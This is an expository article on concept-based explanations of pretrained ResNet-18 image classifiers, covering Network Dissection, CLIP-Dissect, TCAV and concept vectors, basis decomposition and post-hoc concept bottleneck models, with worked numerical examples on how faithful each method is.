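# Concept Explanations of Pretrained ResNet-18 Image Classifiers: Probes, Bottlenecks and Their Faithfulness on Real Photographs

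## ResNet-18, concepts and what a concept explanation claims

ResNet-18 is a convolutional neural network that sorts photographs into categories. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced it as the shallowest of five networks for ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The network turns an image into a long list of numbers, none of them labeled with a meaning, and uses the list to choose a category.

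A concept is a property that a person can name and check in a picture, such as "striped" or "has a curved beak". A concept explanation uses such properties to explain a classifier's output, for example that it labels a photograph a bedroom because there is a bed in it. Researchers mostly produce these explanations in one of two ways. Probing searches a trained network's internal numbers for concepts, using a set of images with concept labels called a probe dataset. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first predicts a score for each named concept and then predicts the category from those scores. Researchers have long used both approaches on ResNet-18, and in several recent audits some have questioned whether the explanations describe what the network actually does.

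### The network

The standard input is a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. A convolution with 64 filters and a pooling step reduce it to a 56 × 56 grid with 64 values at each position. Four stages follow, and each one after the first halves the grid's height and width and doubles the number of values per position, so the grids go from 56 × 56 × 64 to 28 × 28 × 128, 14 × 14 × 256 and finally 7 × 7 × 512. Each stage has two residual blocks, and each block has two 3 × 3 convolutions. These sixteen convolutions, the initial convolution and a final linear layer make up the eighteen layers in the name.

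A residual block computes

y = F(x) + x, where F(x) = W₂ σ(W₁ x).

x is the block's input, W₁ and W₂ are its two convolutions, and σ sets negative numbers to zero (a further σ follows the addition). The added x bypasses the convolutions along a "shortcut". Where a new stage changes the size of the grid, zero padding or a linear map gives the two terms matching dimensions. He and colleagues had noticed that deeper plain networks ended up with higher training error than shallower ones, and they reasoned that a block would be easier to train if it only had to learn a correction to its input. At eighteen layers the shortcuts hardly affect accuracy. With ten crops per test image, ResNet-18 misclassified 27.88% of ImageNet's validation set, and the same network without shortcuts misclassified 27.94%. At 34 layers, the shortcuts reduced the error from 28.54% to 25.03%.

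For concept explanations the last steps matter most. Average pooling takes the mean of each of the 512 channels over the 49 positions of the final grid. The result is a list z of 512 numbers, the pooled features, and one linear layer turns it into a score for each category k:

s_k = w_k · z + b_k.

Pooling discards position, since z holds only the average response of each channel. Even before pooling, a grid position corresponds only loosely to a place in the image. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the receptive field of a network such as ResNet-18, meaning the part of the image that can influence one grid position, covers most or all of the image.

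The linear layer makes it easy to calculate how a direction in the 512-dimensional feature space affects the category scores. Suppose a researcher has found a direction v that stands for "red". Adding a small amount ε of v to the pooled features changes the score for category k by exactly ε(w_k · v) for every image. It is harder to show that v really stands for red.

Researchers keep choosing ResNet-18 because it is small and earlier studies used it, although deeper residual networks are more accurate. With the ImageNet weights that the software library PyTorch distributes, it gets 69.758% of images right at the first guess. The file takes up only 44.7 MB, with 11,689,512 parameters, and one pass through the network takes about 1.8 billion multiply-adds, against 11.3 billion for the 152-layer version, so experiments with hundreds of concepts need relatively little computation. Using the same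 network as earlier studies also lets readers compare new results with old ones. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) chose a ResNet-18 scene classifier "following prior work", and *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) still uses ResNet-18 for its standard CBM.

### Four networks called "pretrained"

The backbone is the part of a network that turns an image into features, and it is frozen if the researcher leaves its weights unchanged. Authors call almost any ResNet-18 backbone "pretrained", a word that covers four different situations.

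The backbone may have frozen ImageNet weights. Ramaswamy and colleagues extracted features from such a network and fitted a logistic regression to them for each concept, to find out how hard the concepts are to learn. This kind of network has not been trained on the scene or bird task, so recovering a concept from it with a probe gives evidence about general-purpose features but little evidence about how any particular scene or bird classifier decides. Caltech, which hosts the standard bird dataset, also warns that the dataset's images overlap with ImageNet, so the network may have been trained on some of the test images.

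Ramaswamy and colleagues set out to explain the predictions of a finished scene classifier with frozen Places365 weights.

A post-hoc CBM is a bottleneck that researchers add to a trained backbone without changing it, usually a backbone trained to classify bird species. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) used a downloaded ResNet-18 that already classified 200 species, without training it further. Its pooled features have the same length as those of the ImageNet network, but their contents are very different because training has arranged them to separate species. Any score computed from these features, whatever it is called, can therefore carry a good deal of information about the species.

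Finally, a researcher may start from ImageNet weights and continue training the whole network together with the concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) marks ResNet-18 as a trained component of its CBM. This training produces a new model, and the concept scores explain that model, not the classifier the weights came from. *Now You See Me (CME)* (2020) makes this point about a CBM for birds, which "does not attempt to approximate/analyse the CUB model" and instead learns the same task from scratch using concept information. Such a model may be accurate and well explained, but it provides no evidence about how an ordinary bird classifier works.

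Where the concept layer attaches also varies. Post-hoc CBMs normally take the 512 pooled features as input. In both *Concepts Worth Having* and *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, the standard CBM's concept layer instead takes the network's 1,000 category outputs, or 200 species outputs for birds. At the start of training, each bird concept is therefore a weighted sum of species scores, roughly the reverse of the intended design, in which species are predicted from concepts.

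### The datasets

Places365 is a collection of scene photographs with about 1.8 million training images in 365 categories, according to *Semantic-embedded Similarity Prototype for Scene Recognition* (2023). The category list began with words that can complete the phrase "I am in a place", according to *Places* (2016), and it covers spaces that a human body would fit into, including closets and showers. The labels name the scene and not the objects in it, so explaining "bedroom" by "bed" requires concept labels from another source.

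Concept explanations usually take their labels from Broden. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) describes Broden as a combination of several labelled datasets with a shared vocabulary of 1,197 classes, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most labels apply to single pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Two of Broden's source datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, also serve as probe datasets on their own. Ramaswamy and colleagues used 19,733 images from ADE20k and 10,103 from Pascal, both with labels for objects and their parts.

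CUB-200-2011, the standard dataset for birds, contains 11,788 Flickr photographs of 200 species, with about 60 for most species (Wah, Branson and colleagues, *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*). Crowd workers marked 15 body parts in each photograph and labelled 312 yes-or-no attributes, in 28 groups such as belly colour. Most concept research uses a version that Koh and colleagues prepared in 2020 for the original CBM. It keeps only 112 of the attributes and gives all images of a species the same majority-vote labels.

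Elements consists of computer-drawn images, not photographs. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, wrote a program that draws simple objects and lets the researcher set their colour, brightness, size, shape, texture, texture shift and position. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, used shape, colour and texture, so a typical object is a "red striped square".

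A synthetic dataset like Elements avoids problems that photographs have however carefully they are collected and labelled. In photographs of homes, beds and bedrooms appear together, and labellers overlook things or guess. Nicolson and colleagues objected to an earlier benchmark, which inserts objects into real scenes, because real images make it hard to establish how a concept truly relates to a class. In Elements, the program that draws a red square also writes the label "red", so the label is right. Colour can vary independently of shape, and the researcher knows the rule that defines each class. If that rule makes colour matter and a network classifies every combination of properties correctly, its output must depend on colour. The same inference fails for photographs, where a network could get the colour-dependent classes right by using something that happens to accompany the colour.

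The pictures are unrealistic, showing geometric shapes on a white background, so a method that works on them has passed an easy test. I would give more weight to failures. If a method cannot recover "striped" when the labels are perfect and nothing else varies with the stripes, there is little reason to trust it on photographs of birds.

### What "because of its red plumage" can mean

In a hypothetical example, a classifier labels a photograph "cardinal", and the accompanying explanation is "because of its red plumage". Accepting this explanation means accepting three claims that need different evidence.

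One claim is concept validity, which means that on the images the classifier has to sort, the score for red plumage is high when the bird has red plumage and low when it does not. Checking this requires reliable labels for individual images. Another claim is grounding, which means that the score depends on the region a person would inspect, here the feathers. If a researcher covers the feathers, the score should fall, and if she covers a branch, it should not change. The remaining claim is attribution faithfulness, which means that the importance the explanation assigns to red plumage matches its actual effect on the output. If the explanation attributes the "cardinal" prediction mostly to red plumage, repainting the bird brown should remove most of that class's lead over the others.

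A concept score can be valid without being grounded. If cardinals were the only red birds in the dataset, a score for "red" that depended entirely on the crest and beak would separate red birds from all others without error. Saralajew and colleagues found similar scores in a BagNet-33, not a ResNet-18. When all images of a species had the same labels, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts depended mainly on the head.

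A score can also fail in the opposite way. It may depend only on the feathers but be high for any bright colour, so that an orange oriole scores high for red. A map of the influential pixels would still look convincing, because it would highlight the feathers.

A score for red plumage can also be right, and right because of the feathers, even though the classifier doesn't use it. The classifier might rely only on the crest and the black face. An explanation based on correlations will still list red plumage, because red accompanies the prediction. The simplest method that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested, a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from the concept labels in the probe dataset, runs this risk. People supplied the concepts, so "bed" means bed unless an image is mislabeled, but the coefficients show only which concepts go along with a prediction. Ramaswamy and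 colleagues concede in a footnote that explanations would ideally be causal.

An attribution can be faithful even when the concept it names is invalid. In a CBM with a linear final layer, the class score is a weighted sum of concept scores plus a constant, so the contribution of each concept score is known exactly. This is still true if we give the name "red plumage" to an arbitrary direction in the 512 pooled features. The attribution is faithful to the score, but it has nothing to do with plumage unless the score is also valid. In some models, the concept contributions cover only part of what determines the output. For example, Yuksekgonul and colleagues offer a hybrid version of their method that adds a second term, computed directly from the pooled features, to recover lost accuracy.

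Researchers use the word "faithful" for different items on this list. Schmalwasser and colleagues call a bottleneck faithful if its concept scores have the lowest expected error on the task's images, which is concept validity. Saralajew and colleagues use "spatial faithfulness" for whether a score peaks near the right body part, which is grounding. Nicolson and colleagues, who built Elements partly to study the faithfulness of explanation methods, distinguish whether a network represents a concept from whether its prediction uses the concept. Their sense is the closest to attribution faithfulness. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) uses another sense, in which a CBM with a bypass around its concepts shows "reduced faithfulness to the bottleneck constraint".

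A score can be faithful by one definition and unfaithful by another. In the dataset where only cardinals are red, the score that depends on crest and beak has no error, so it is perfectly faithful by Schmalwasser and colleagues' definition, but it would fail a test of spatial faithfulness on the first image.

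## Reading concepts out of a trained ResNet-18: neuron labels, concept vectors and probes

Probing methods differ in what the researcher looks for in the network's internal activations, such as a single channel that responds to beds or a direction in the 512-dimensional feature space. The simplest method skips these activations and relates the concepts in a picture directly to the network's output. At the last layer of ResNet-18, several of these methods reduce to a few lines of arithmetic, so we can see exactly what they measure.

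### Naming single channels

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) treats every channel as a possible detector of a concept and checks whether its strongest responses fall on image areas that people have labelled with that concept. The procedure for one channel in the last stage of ResNet-18 is as follows.

1. Run every Broden image through the network and keep the channel's activation map, which is a 7 × 7 grid for a standard input.
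2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the channel's activations exceed, counting all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the concept masks by interpolation, and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled by the number that are marked, labelled or both.

With M for the marked pixels and L for the labelled ones, both counted over the whole dataset, the score is the intersection over union:

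IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|.

A channel counts as a detector if its IoU with some concept is above 0.04, and the concept with the highest IoU becomes its label. Bau and colleagues then count how many different concepts have a detector and use this number to compare layers and networks.

A cut-off of 0.04 is low. Suppose a channel's marked area is 2,000 pixels, the beds in the dataset cover 10,000, and the two overlap in 600. The IoU is 600/11,400, or 0.053, so the channel gets the label "bed", although 70% of its marked pixels lie outside any bed and 94% of the bed area is unmarked. Low IoUs are partly due to the 0.5% threshold, because a concept that covers far more than 0.5% of the image area will have a low IoU even if every marked pixel falls on it. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, which supports the comparison between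 networks more than it supports any single label.

The labels also depend on the vocabulary. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* acknowledges that a channel will score badly if it matches a concept missing from Broden. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that many channels get a different label when the probe dataset changes.

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, do without labelled images. They use CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts to give matching pairs similar vectors. Any collection of pictures can serve as the probe images and any list of words as the concepts; their default list is the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP supplies a similarity for every picture and word. The researcher also records the channel's mean activation on every picture, and the label is the word whose similarities best match those activations. The choice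 of matching rule matters a great deal. Cosine similarity does poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to pictures that barely activate the channel. The rule that worked best builds on

log p(t | B) − λ log p(t),

where t is a word and B is the set of pictures that activate the channel most. The second term penalises words that suit almost any picture. The final version replaces the hard boundary of B with a probability that each picture belongs to it.

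Oikarinen and Weng tested the labels on the 365 final-layer outputs of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, where the right answer is the category name. For the 267 categories whose names appear in Broden, CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 155 (58.05%) and Network Dissection for 117 (43.82%). Both methods used Broden's images and concepts, but only Network Dissection used its human labels. The test covers only outputs trained to represent named categories. The 512 channels before them have no official names, and CLIP-Dissect sometimes gives a hidden channel a higher-level concept than the evidence warrants. CLIP-Dissect also discards location by averaging the activation map, so its labels give no evidence about grounding, whereas Network Dissection compares positions.

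### Concept vectors and TCAV

A network may represent a concept by a combination of channels, so Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, look for a direction in a layer's activation space. The analyst collects pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects, and negative examples, usually random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations at the chosen layer. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector v perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept examples. Kim and colleagues needed as few as 30 pictures per concept in some cases.

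Their method for testing with CAVs, TCAV, measures how the score of a class responds to a small step along v. If a is the activation of an image at the chosen layer and h_k(a) is the score that the rest of the network computes for class k, the sensitivity is the directional derivative

S = ∇h_k(a) · v.

The TCAV score is the share of the images of class k for which S is positive. A TCAV score of 0.8 for "striped" and "zebra" means that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 80% of the zebra images. The TCAV score doesn't depend on the size of S, although Kim and colleagues note that a researcher could use it.

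Any two sets of pictures, even random ones, produce a CAV. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues train the CAV repeatedly, typically 500 times with different random negatives, and run a t-test on the resulting TCAV scores. They keep the concept only if the scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, the test removed "dotted", which had received a high score for zebras.

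### What TCAV can measure at the pooled features

The class score is linear in the pooled features, so its gradient with respect to them is w_k. In a toy example with two features, let the weights for "bedroom" be w = (2, −1), with b = 0, and let the CAV for "bed" be v = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose a researcher adds 0.1v to the features of each of two bedroom photographs.

| Photograph | Pooled features | Bedroom score | Score after the step | Change |
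|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 5.00 | 5.04 | 0.04 |
| B | (0.5, 2) | −1.00 | −0.96 | 0.04 |

The photographs differ greatly, but the change is the same. Divided by the step length, it is 0.4, which equals w · v = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8. S is therefore 0.4 for every bedroom photograph, and the TCAV score is 1. If w · v were zero or negative, the score would be 0, so the TCAV score at this layer can only be 0 or 1.

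A score of 1 therefore provides very little information about a concept's importance, because a CAV with w · v = 0.001 also gets 1. A small rotation of the CAV can also reverse the result. If new negative examples rotate it by about 21 degrees to (0.28, 0.96), w · v becomes −0.4 and the score drops from 1 to 0. The significance test does not fully solve this problem, because with 500 runs it detects even a weak tendency. If 300 runs gave 1 and 200 gave 0, the mean of 0.6 would differ significantly from 0.5, although two in five CAVs implied the opposite conclusion.

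Raising the "bedroom" score also does not necessarily make "bedroom" a more likely prediction. Suppose the weights for "hotel room" are (3, −1). The same step raises the "hotel room" score by 0.10, so the lead of "bedroom" shrinks by 0.06 even though its TCAV score is 1. At this layer, it is more informative to report w_k · v itself and compare it across classes.

Earlier layers behave differently because further convolutions follow them, along with the operation σ, which sets negative numbers to zero. Which numbers become zero depends on the image, so the gradient does too. For example, the score might be 3σ(a₁ − a₂) − a₁, where a₁ and a₂ are activations at an earlier layer. Increasing a₁ slightly changes the score at a rate of +2 if a₁ is larger than a₂, and −1 if it is smaller. If a₁ is larger in 70 of 100 bedroom photographs, the TCAV score is 0.7. Intermediate scores thus reflect real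 differences between images, but only where the rest of the network is nonlinear.

### Choices that change a concept vector

The analyst chooses the layer. In GoogLeNet and Inception V3, Kim and colleagues found that linear classifiers could recognise simple concepts such as colours at every depth, while objects and people became easier to recognise in later layers. The layer also determines the length of the CAV, which in ResNet-18 has 512 entries on the pooled features but 100,352 on the 28 × 28 × 128 grid, one for each channel at each position. With 30 positive and 30 negative pictures, a linear classifier can almost always separate the two sets perfectly in either space, even if the labels are random. Only accuracy on held-out pictures, which Kim and colleagues used, indicates that the layer contains the concept.

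The negative examples determine which differences the vector captures. If the positives are bedrooms with a bed and the negatives are random photographs, curtains, lamps and indoor light separate the sets as well as the bed does. These other differences are much smaller if the negatives are bedrooms photographed with the bed out of view. A concept set can also bring other features with it. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes using a CAV built from pictures of CEOs, the three closest matches were pinstripes. For finer distinctions, they propose relative CAVs, whose negatives show related concepts, such as dots and meshes when the concept is stripes. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) likewise takes the negatives for each concept from image segments that show other concepts.

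The method used to compute the vector also matters, because a direction that separates two groups well may not be the direction in which the concept moves the features. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) give a two-dimensional example in *Navigating Neural Space*. Suppose that stripes raise the first feature by 1 and leave the second unchanged, so the true concept direction is (1, 0). Brightness varies independently of stripes and moves both features together. A classifier can then improve its predictions by subtracting some of the second feature from the first, which reduces the effect of brightness. It therefore gives the second feature a negative weight, even though stripes don't affect it. If the shared brightness signal has a variance of 1 along the diagonal and the remaining noise in each feature has a variance of 0.1, their formula gives a best separating direction of about (1, −0.83),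 roughly 40 degrees from the true direction.

Their alternative, the pattern-based CAV, reverses the regression. Where a classifier predicts the concept label t from the features a, the pattern-based method predicts each feature from the label:

h = cov(a, t) / var(t).

For yes-or-no labels, this equals the mean features of images with the concept minus the mean features of images without it. In the example, brightness has the same average in both groups, so it cancels and leaves (1, 0). The vector also scales properly with the features, so multiplying one feature by 1,000 multiplies its entry by 1,000, whereas the corresponding weight of an unpenalised logistic regression shrinks by that factor.

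The proof of this protection assumes that the disturbing signal is independent of the concept label, a limit that matters for photographs. Suppose that lamps appear in 90% of the pictures with beds and 10% of those without, and that each object adds its own vector to the features. The difference of means is then the bed vector plus 0.8 times the lamp vector. A pattern-based CAV therefore resists signals that are correlated between features, but not concepts that occur together in the probe dataset. Pahde and colleagues list separating correlated concepts as future work.

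Pahde and colleagues tested the vectors' directions by comparing activations for pairs of images that differ only in the concept. On three controlled datasets and in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older network, the pattern-based CAVs were closer to the true direction than CAVs from a support vector machine, the most common choice of linear classifier. The support vector machine's CAVs were better for detecting whether the concept was present.

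The evidence from ResNet-18 is weaker. One experiment used a version of FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds, in which a single part defines each class and the other parts are random. A network trained on these images must use the defining part, so the TCAV score should be far from 0.5. On ResNet-18 every type of CAV reached the maximum distance from 0.5, but a random vector might have done so too. If the activations came from the end of the last block, only average pooling and the linear layer follow, so the gradient is w_k/49 at every position in every image and any vector would score 0 or 1. The experiment also counted distance from 0.5 in either direction, so a vector with the wrong sign would have scored perfectly as well. The concepts were poorly localised on this network. On VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, where the scores did vary, only the pattern-based CAVs reached the maximum.

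Pahde and colleagues also used CAVs to make ResNet-18 rely less on an unwanted cue, by training it further with a penalty on sensitivity along the CAV. In a skin-lesion dataset, the cue was a timestamp they had pasted onto some melanoma images. When every test image carried the timestamp, accuracy was 54% before correction, at most 60% with classifier CAVs and 73% with the pattern-based CAV. On images without timestamps, the pattern-based correction lowered accuracy from 84% to 76%, a larger drop than the other CAVs caused. On hand X-rays with a brightness cue, logistic-regression CAVs did better than pattern-based ones (74% against 67%).

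The best concept vector depends on its purpose. Pahde and colleagues recommend the pattern-based CAV for testing sensitivity, but acknowledge that a classifier CAV may be better for deciding whether a concept is present, as post-hoc CBMs must. Elisha and colleagues chose the difference of means for their 2026 method, citing earlier evidence that classifier CAVs are sensitive to outliers and to the selection of examples.

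### Splitting a class into concepts

TCAV examines one concept at a time and gives no indication of how much of a class remains unexplained. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, instead try to write the whole class weight vector as a sum of concept vectors:

w_k = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + s_n q_n + r.

Each q is a concept vector, each s is a positive coefficient, and r is the residual, the part of w_k that the chosen concepts cannot reproduce. As *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) points out, the concept vectors are obtained in the same way as CAVs. Unlike CAVs, they always come from the layer before the final scores, and the researcher uses them differently.

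Zhou and colleagues took 660 objects and parts from Broden and trained a logistic classifier for each one on individual positions of the last convolutional grid, with 20 negative positions for each positive one. They subtracted the average weight vector from each classifier's weights and scaled the result to length 1. To explain a class, they used a greedy search that repeatedly added the concept leaving the smallest residual with all coefficients positive, then refit the coefficients. They required positive coefficients because people find "bedroom, because there is no sink" harder to understand than a list of things that are present.

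Taking the dot product of the equation with an image's pooled features z splits the image's score for class k into one contribution s_i(q_i · z) per concept, a residual contribution r · z and the constant b_k. Since z is an average over the grid, each contribution also has a heatmap that shows where in the image it arises.

The toy bedroom example shows how much this adds to TCAV. Suppose "bed" is the only concept, with the same vector (0.6, 0.8) as before. The best coefficient is 0.4, and the residual is (1.76, −1.32). For photograph A, "bed" contributes 1.04 to the score of 5 and the residual contributes 3.96. So "bed", which had a perfect TCAV score, accounts for 21% of the bedroom score, and no named concept accounts for the rest.

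The residual can also be large in practice, averaging 65.9% on a ResNet-50 scene classifier. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the 660 concepts leave most of that network's behaviour unexplained. They add that a larger vocabulary might not remove the residual, since a network may rely on visual features that match no natural human concept. The training instructions in their public code use a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. The concept classifiers for that network reached a mean average precision of 0.784 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.804 for ResNet-50 and 0.625 for AlexNet, a much older network.

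In one of their ResNet-18 examples, the network labelled a photograph of a recreation room "art school". The explanation listed the concepts hand, paper and drawing. The table in the picture was covered with playing cards, so the decomposition gives a plausible account of the mistake. The sum is exact because the residual contains whatever the concepts leave out, but like the weighted sum in a CBM, it would be just as exact if the concepts had the wrong names. The coefficients also depend on one another. When two concept vectors are nearly parallel, as "sofa" and "armchair" might be, adding one can remove most of the other's weight without any change in the network.

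The labels from Network Dissection fit into the same equation if the 512 single channels are the basis. Channel i then contributes w_ki z_i, and there is no residual. Zhou and colleagues used this as a baseline. Each contribution is again exact, so the explanation's accuracy depends on whether a label with an IoU of perhaps 0.05 describes the channel.

### Predicting the output from concept labels

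The regression that Ramaswamy and colleagues used as a baseline needs only two records for each image in the probe dataset: a list c of zeros and ones for the concepts that people labelled, and a record y of whether the network predicted "bedroom". Logistic regression chooses coefficients β to minimise

Σ loss(y, β · c + β₀) + λ Σ |β_j|,

where the first sum runs over images and the second over concepts. The second term, the L1 penalty, pushes coefficients to exactly zero and so shortens the list. Even so, their explanation of one bedroom prediction on the Places365 ResNet-18 has 37 concepts. It begins with +4.2 for bed, −1.5 for coffee table, +1.3 for sky and −1.3 for sofa.

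The coefficient for bed looks reasonable, and the negative ones probably help to tell bedrooms from living rooms. Sky has the third-largest coefficient, though it is hardly part of a bedroom. It may stand in for a window or for some peculiarity of the probe images, but we can't tell which from the regression. If pillows appear almost wherever beds do, the penalty also tends to make the regression keep one of the two concepts and drop the other, so a concept's absence from the list is poor evidence that the network ignores it.

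### Readable does not mean used

An accurate probe shows that a simple calculation can recover a concept from the features, but not that the rest of the network performs any such calculation. In the toy bedroom example, suppose that curtains shift the pooled features along (1, 2). A probe could detect curtains without error, but the shift changes the bedroom score by 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. A network trained on hundreds of categories will contain many directions that a probe can detect but that have no effect on a particular class, because information that is useless for one category may help with another.

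*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that Network Dissection measures the overlap between a channel and a concept, which does not show whether removing the channel would affect how the network handles the concept. It adds that even in the 152-layer ResNet, the most interpretable network by Bau and colleagues' measure, only a small fraction of channels pass the 4% mark, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any channel.

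Bau and colleagues had already addressed a related doubt, that the labels might be due to chance. They replaced the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet with random mixtures of those channels, by rotating the feature space. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so the individual channels match human concepts better than random mixtures do. Human raters also judged the labels for channels that people could interpret. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels.

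This is good evidence that many labels are meaningful, but the rotation experiment also supports the critics. If the network's next step undoes the rotation, its outputs are exactly the same as before, even though it has 80% fewer detectors. The number of detectors therefore cannot show how a network reaches its decisions. Bau and colleagues accept this, and conclude that interpretability is separate from the ability to discriminate between classes. At the pooled layer of ResNet-18, the final weights give each channel's direct effect on a class, so the remaining doubt there is whether the label describes the channel correctly.

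TCAV answers the objection better, because it uses the derivative of the network's own class score, which is zero along any direction the network ignores. But this derivative measures sensitivity to the concept vector, which can differ from sensitivity to the concept itself. Pahde and colleagues constructed a classifier with weights (1, −1) and a concept that moves the data along (1, 1), so the concept has no effect on the output. The pattern-based CAV correctly gave zero sensitivity. The CAV from a support vector machine tilted to cancel an unrelated signal, and its apparent sensitivity was positive or negative depending on the direction of that signal. The significance test does not catch this error, because a vector that tilts the same way in every run gives consistent scores.

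Kim and colleagues' best evidence for TCAV comes from an experiment with captions. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written at the bottom of each picture, and varied how often the word was wrong. They then tested each network on photographs without captions, where a network that relied on the words would do badly. The TCAV scores for "image" and "caption" closely followed these results. For cabs, the networks relied mainly on the image however often the captions were wrong, and for cucumbers they relied more on the image as the captions became less reliable. The concepts were unusually easy to separate, though, because a caption occupies its own strip of the picture and they could scramble all the other pixels when they built its CAV.

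Other researchers now use CAVs to change networks or their predictions. Delzer and Bender's (2026) *Reproducibility study* of methods against misleading cues includes one method that removes the component of the features along a CAV and another that penalises sensitivity to the CAV during further training. Conceptual counterfactual explanations search for the concepts whose addition or removal would correct a mistaken prediction. Moving the features along a CAV and recording the new output tests whether the network uses that direction, but any error in the vector also affects the result. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the photographs themselves, which is easy when the concept is a printed word but much harder when it is an object such as the bed in a bedroom.

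## Putting a concept bottleneck on a frozen ResNet-18

A probe can find a concept in a network that doesn't use it. A CBM rules this out by design, because its class scores depend on the image only through the concept scores. But inserting a bottleneck into a trained ResNet-18 replaces the network's last layer, which creates a new classifier that may classify images differently from the original.

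### The original CBM

The CBM that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020 learns from images with both concept labels c and a class label y. A concept layer turns the backbone's features z into K concept scores between 0 and 1, and a class layer turns these scores into class probabilities:

ĉ = sigmoid(W_c z + b_c), ŷ = softmax(W_y ĉ + b_y).

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* writes the training objective, summed over images, as

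Σ [CE(ŷ, y) + λ BCE(ĉ, c)].

The cross-entropy CE is large when the model gives the true class a low probability. The binary cross-entropy BCE is large when the model gives the correct yes-or-no label of a concept a low probability, and λ sets the weight of this concept loss.

Koh and colleagues trained the two layers in three ways. In independent training, the concept layer learns from the images and the class layer learns from the human concept labels. The class layer therefore receives zeros and ones during training, but scores such as 0.7 at test time. Sequential training avoids this mismatch by training the concept layer first and then training the class layer on the scores it predicts. Joint training minimises both terms of the objective together, so the class loss also affects the concept scores.

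The effect of joint training depends on λ, the weight on the concept loss. Suppose a bird has red wings, and lowering its "red wing" score from 0.9 to 0.6 would reduce the class loss by 0.1. The concept loss would rise by about 0.41, so the worse concept score gives a lower total loss whenever λ is below about 0.25. The scores can then carry class information that the concept names do not express. Researchers have since measured this effect, called leakage, in CBMs on bird photographs.

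Concept embedding models (CEMs), which Zarlenga and colleagues proposed in 2022, widen the bottleneck. For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the image, e⁺ for "present" and e⁻ for "absent", and a probability p that the concept is present. The class layer receives the mixture

e = p e⁺ + (1 − p) e⁻.

With 112 concepts and vectors of length 16, the class layer receives 1,792 numbers, 3.5 times as many as the 512 pooled features. Two birds that both have p = 1 for "red wing" can still have different vectors, so the vectors can encode details that the concept's name leaves out. Schmalwasser and colleagues describe the design as a response to the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. One drawback is that p no longer determines how much a concept contributes to a class, because the contribution is now a dot product between the mixed vector and a vector of weights.

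CBMs and CEMs normally train the backbone too, so their concepts explain only the new network. Freezing the backbone keeps the earlier classifier's pooled features the same for every photograph, but the bottleneck still replaces the layer that turned those features into a decision.

### The post-hoc construction

A researcher builds a post-hoc CBM on ResNet-18 as follows.

1. Remove the final linear layer and record the 512 pooled features z of every training image.
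2. Choose K concepts and find a direction c_j in feature space for each one. Together, the directions form the concept bank, a table of K × 512 numbers.
3. Compute a score u_j = c_j · z for each concept.
4. Fit a linear layer from the K scores to the classes, with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero.

The new score for class k is

s′_k = Σ_j θ_kj u_j + b_k,

where θ_kj is the weight of concept j for that class. Replacing u_j by c_j · z gives

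s′_k = (Σ_j θ_kj c_j) · z + b_k.

A post-hoc CBM of this kind is therefore still a linear classifier on the pooled features, but each class's weight vector must be a linear combination of concept directions. Zhou and colleagues' decomposition keeps the original weight vector w_k and splits it into concept vectors and a residual, whereas a post-hoc CBM replaces w_k with a newly fitted vector that has no residual.

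A bottleneck with fewer concepts restricts the classifier more. With 112 bird concepts, the features can vary in at least 400 of their 512 dimensions without changing the output. Once the concept directions span all 512 dimensions, the bottleneck allows any linear classifier, and only the sparsity penalty limits the model. Random directions can therefore match the accuracies of these methods, as controlled tests confirm.

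### PCBM

PCBM takes its directions from labelled pictures. For each concept, Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine on 50 pictures with the concept and 50 without it, and used the resulting CAV as the direction. The score is z · c_j divided by the squared length of c_j. With M classes, the last layer minimises

mean CE(ŷ, y) + (λ / KM) Σ [α |θ_kj| + (1 − α) θ_kj²].

They set α to 0.99, which makes this almost entirely an L1 penalty.

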